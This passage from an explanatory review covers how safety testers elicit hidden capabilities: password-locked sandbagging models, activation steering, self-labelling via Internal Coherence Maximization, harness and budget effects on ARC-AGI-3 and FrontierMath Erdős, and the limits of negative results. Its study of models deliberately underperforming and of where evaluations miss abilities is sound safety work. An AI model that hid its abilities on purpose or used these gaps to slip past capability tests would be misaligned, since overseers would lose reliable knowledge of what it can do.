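Restoring one ability often restored others. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics was as effective in the other areas as fine-tuning on demonstrations from all of them. Training on programming also improved mathematics, and vice versa, and some of this transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password. Transfer between groups of MMLU subjects was less consistent. Demonstrations from a subject outside the password's scope did little, so testers can't count on training on an unrelated task to restore a hidden ability.

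The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama but often fell well short of their known ability, however many answers they trained on. Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them. On the bug explanations, training on the reference answers never brought a model up to its score with the password. Training on answers from the model that had set the standard brought models very close to their password scores on every task.

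Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers kept 64 of the best answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on programming and bug explanations. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. Combining rewards with mediocre demonstrations often gave good results in fewer steps than rewards alone.

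Real latent abilities may be harder to elicit than those hidden in password-locked models. The password-locked models had received extra training on the tasks, which may have made the skills unusually easy to recover. Their weak answers also came from attempts to imitate good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. In a toy experiment, small models trained with the password from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those that acquired it later. A method's success rate on password-locked models therefore probably overstates its success rate elsewhere.

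### Steering can match fine-tuning, given a good reference

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared steering with fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary steering adds a vector to a model's activations. Their method instead sets the activations' position along one direction to the value it has when the model performs well. If h is the activations, v the direction and t the target value, the new activations are

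h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩·v + t·v

The middle term removes the current position along v, and the last term adds the target position. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between scores with and without the password, and matched fine-tuning on all eleven models. Random noise in the weights and random directions didn't work on any of them.

The exact value mattered because performance jumped at a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was about −28 when the model performed badly and +68 when it performed well. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the position about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Setting it to zero covered only 29% of that distance and recovered 26% of the performance gap. A tester who tried only zero might have concluded that the model lacked the ability or that steering doesn't work. Testers could make the same mistake at an early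 checkpoint if they steer too weakly.

The choice of layers also mattered. Steering at five well-chosen layers beat steering at five random ones by 22 to 45 percentage points, and steering across the whole range of layers sometimes ruined the result. On three models from another research group, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It restored programming ability in three models that specialise in code, but it was fragile in a general reasoning model, where it also made the text less fluent. In another kind of test model, no fixed change to the activations restored coherent answers.

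The biggest limitation is that one half of each pair of activations came from the model performing well. Le and colleagues used about 40 pairs, though two to five were enough, and in the main experiments they got that half by supplying the password. A safety tester has no password, and one who could already get the model to perform well would have little left to discover. The fine-tuning experiments didn't need the password at the elicitation stage, so they are a better guide to what a tester could find unaided.

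### Letting a model label its own examples

Fine-tuning on correct answers requires somebody to know the answers, but for tasks beyond human ability, perhaps nobody does. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that fine-tunes a base model on labels the model generated itself. Each example is a claim, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", which the model labels true or false.

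The algorithm looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Suppose one claim says that honesty is more harmless than lying and another says that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. A model that understands harmlessness will find it easier to predict that the second claim is true if the prompt labels the first as true. For a set of labels D, the score is

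U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label, given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true. Without this term, the model could get a high score by giving every claim the same label. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search for good labels works as follows:

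1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the rest.
3. Where labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).
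5. Lower T gradually and repeat.

The fourth step lets the search recover from a poor early set of labels. T starts at 10, so at first the algorithm has about a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 rounds, T is about 1.3 and the chance is about 2%. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and compared labels from different sources:

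| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which author is a man? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

With only an instruction, the base models had scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. A tester using only that prompt would have missed nearly all of their ability on these tasks. On the last task, which used pairs of blog posts, human annotators scored 60%, so the method elicited an ability that the annotators couldn't have demonstrated.

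This is good evidence of elicitation because nobody gave the model an answer, although people did choose the claims, describe the task and write the consistency rule. The model's mistakes also differed from random ones. The researchers randomly corrupted correct labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels, and the corrupted set worked less well than ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

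They also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the comparison isn't fully independent. On two of the hardest tests of the reward models, most scored near chance, while the Sonnet version trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so good outside labels can evidently provide something that a model's own labels don't.

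### When self-labelling finds the wrong thing

To show where ICM fails, its developers tested it on a hypothetical preference for poems about the sun. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred one always contained the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely detect the word "sun", so the failure was not due to a lack of ability. ICM finds distinctions that are salient to the model, and nothing indicated that the researchers wanted this one.

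Elicitation can be less reliable when another feature of the text stands out more than its truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested probes and prompts that use no correct labels for the task. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two GSM8K solutions. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the prompt was about the facts.

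The methods also did poorly on unbalanced data. The researchers tested whether they could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one (0.5 is guessing). When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on this data exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which number is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the mathematics.

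Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so these results don't apply directly to ICM. But they did test a prompting method that produces labels of similar accuracy, and it had some of the same problems. They warn that failures can go unnoticed. People use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against, so they can't see when the method has picked out the wrong feature.

### The same model in two harnesses

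Testers of the newest models often can't change the weights, but they can change the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Models have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares how many actions they need with how many people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses:

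| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Neither harness contains any information about the games, so switching harnesses is elicitation without training. The gap between them depends on the effort setting and was 80 points at "low". The best run with context management also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

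OpenAI had seen the same effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

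OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it omits provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness shows which model does better under equal conditions, while a tailored one comes closer to showing what a particular model can do. Mixing the two kinds of result causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

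A harness can also supply the skill being tested. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. In that case, much of the problem-solving came from the harness's designers. A high score is evidence of the model's ability only if the harness would help just as much with a game its designers had never seen.

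### More attempts at open problems

The spending limit and the number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. In the official test, each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

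Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different agent setups. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the five problems it solved at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

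Astra reliably solves the two problems from the official test. The other three needed more than $300, and Astra solved two of them only once in three attempts. All this cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

Astra also failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, about three attempts per problem. These failures show that Astra can't usually solve problems from this list on such budgets, but they are much weaker evidence about any one problem. If Astra solved a problem a third of the time, as its record on problem 548 suggests, it would still fail three times in a row in 30% of cases. At a success rate of 10%, it would do so in 73%.

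The test also requires a formal proof in Lean, which can be much longer than the same proof in prose. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money before it finished the formal version. In addition, the budget display priced Astra's work at about half the true rate, so it showed about $160 when the model had spent $300. Astra might have paced itself differently if the display had been accurate.

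By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is 12 more than Astra solved in the attempts Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The 12 additional solutions don't show that Astra could have solved those problems, since a stronger model or a mathematician may have solved them.

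Many more attempts at each problem can support a firmer claim that a model lacks a capability. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and concluded that another 100 attempts wouldn't reveal many more problems it could solve. This conclusion applies to GPT-5 in that harness, and later models could do far more.

### What a negative result allows a safety tester to claim

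By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published plans to include fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous capabilities, because prompts alone miss too much. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, for example, used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to look for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results weaken what one can conclude from such a test. If the earlier model was weak in these areas, fine-tuning on its answers could have left the new model performing below its real ability, as happened with answers from Llama 7B.

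A tester can strengthen a negative result by first trying the elicitation method on models known to have a similar ability. Suppose a tester puts the chance that a new model has a dangerous ability at 30%, and the method finds such an ability in 90% of the models known to have it. If the method finds nothing in the new model, the chance drops to about 4%. If the method works on only half of the known models, the chance drops only to about 18%. Both figures assume that the suspected ability is as easy to elicit as the one in the known models, the assumption that Greenblatt and colleagues doubt most.

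The tester can then make a limited claim, for instance that 200 attempts with two harnesses, 500 expert demonstrations and $300 per attempt produced no success. If the attempts were independent, the success rate under those conditions is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, and it doesn't apply to the next model, whose abilities might be forecast with an emergence law.

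The value of such a claim depends on what other people can do with the model. If they can reach it only through the developer's service, a test that included fine-tuning has probably drawn out more than most of them could. People who have the weights can do their own fine-tuning, add tools and spend more than the tester did. The password-locked experiments don't measure what these efforts could add, because they test only for abilities that some prompt could have brought out.

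When heavy fine-tuning succeeds, evaluators also need to check whether the demonstrations taught the ability rather than elicited it. Excess description length is one way to examine this. For safety, the distinction matters less than how hard the ability is to produce. If 500 demonstrations are enough to produce a dangerous ability and an attacker could collect them, the model is dangerous in the attacker's hands whether training elicited the ability or taught it.

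Negative results also go out of date. A safety case that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 would have needed a new test once OpenAI changed the two settings, even though the model was the same. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both kinds of harness, and Epoch publishes its budgets and agent code. If safety testers did the same, readers could more easily see which results a better harness might overturn.
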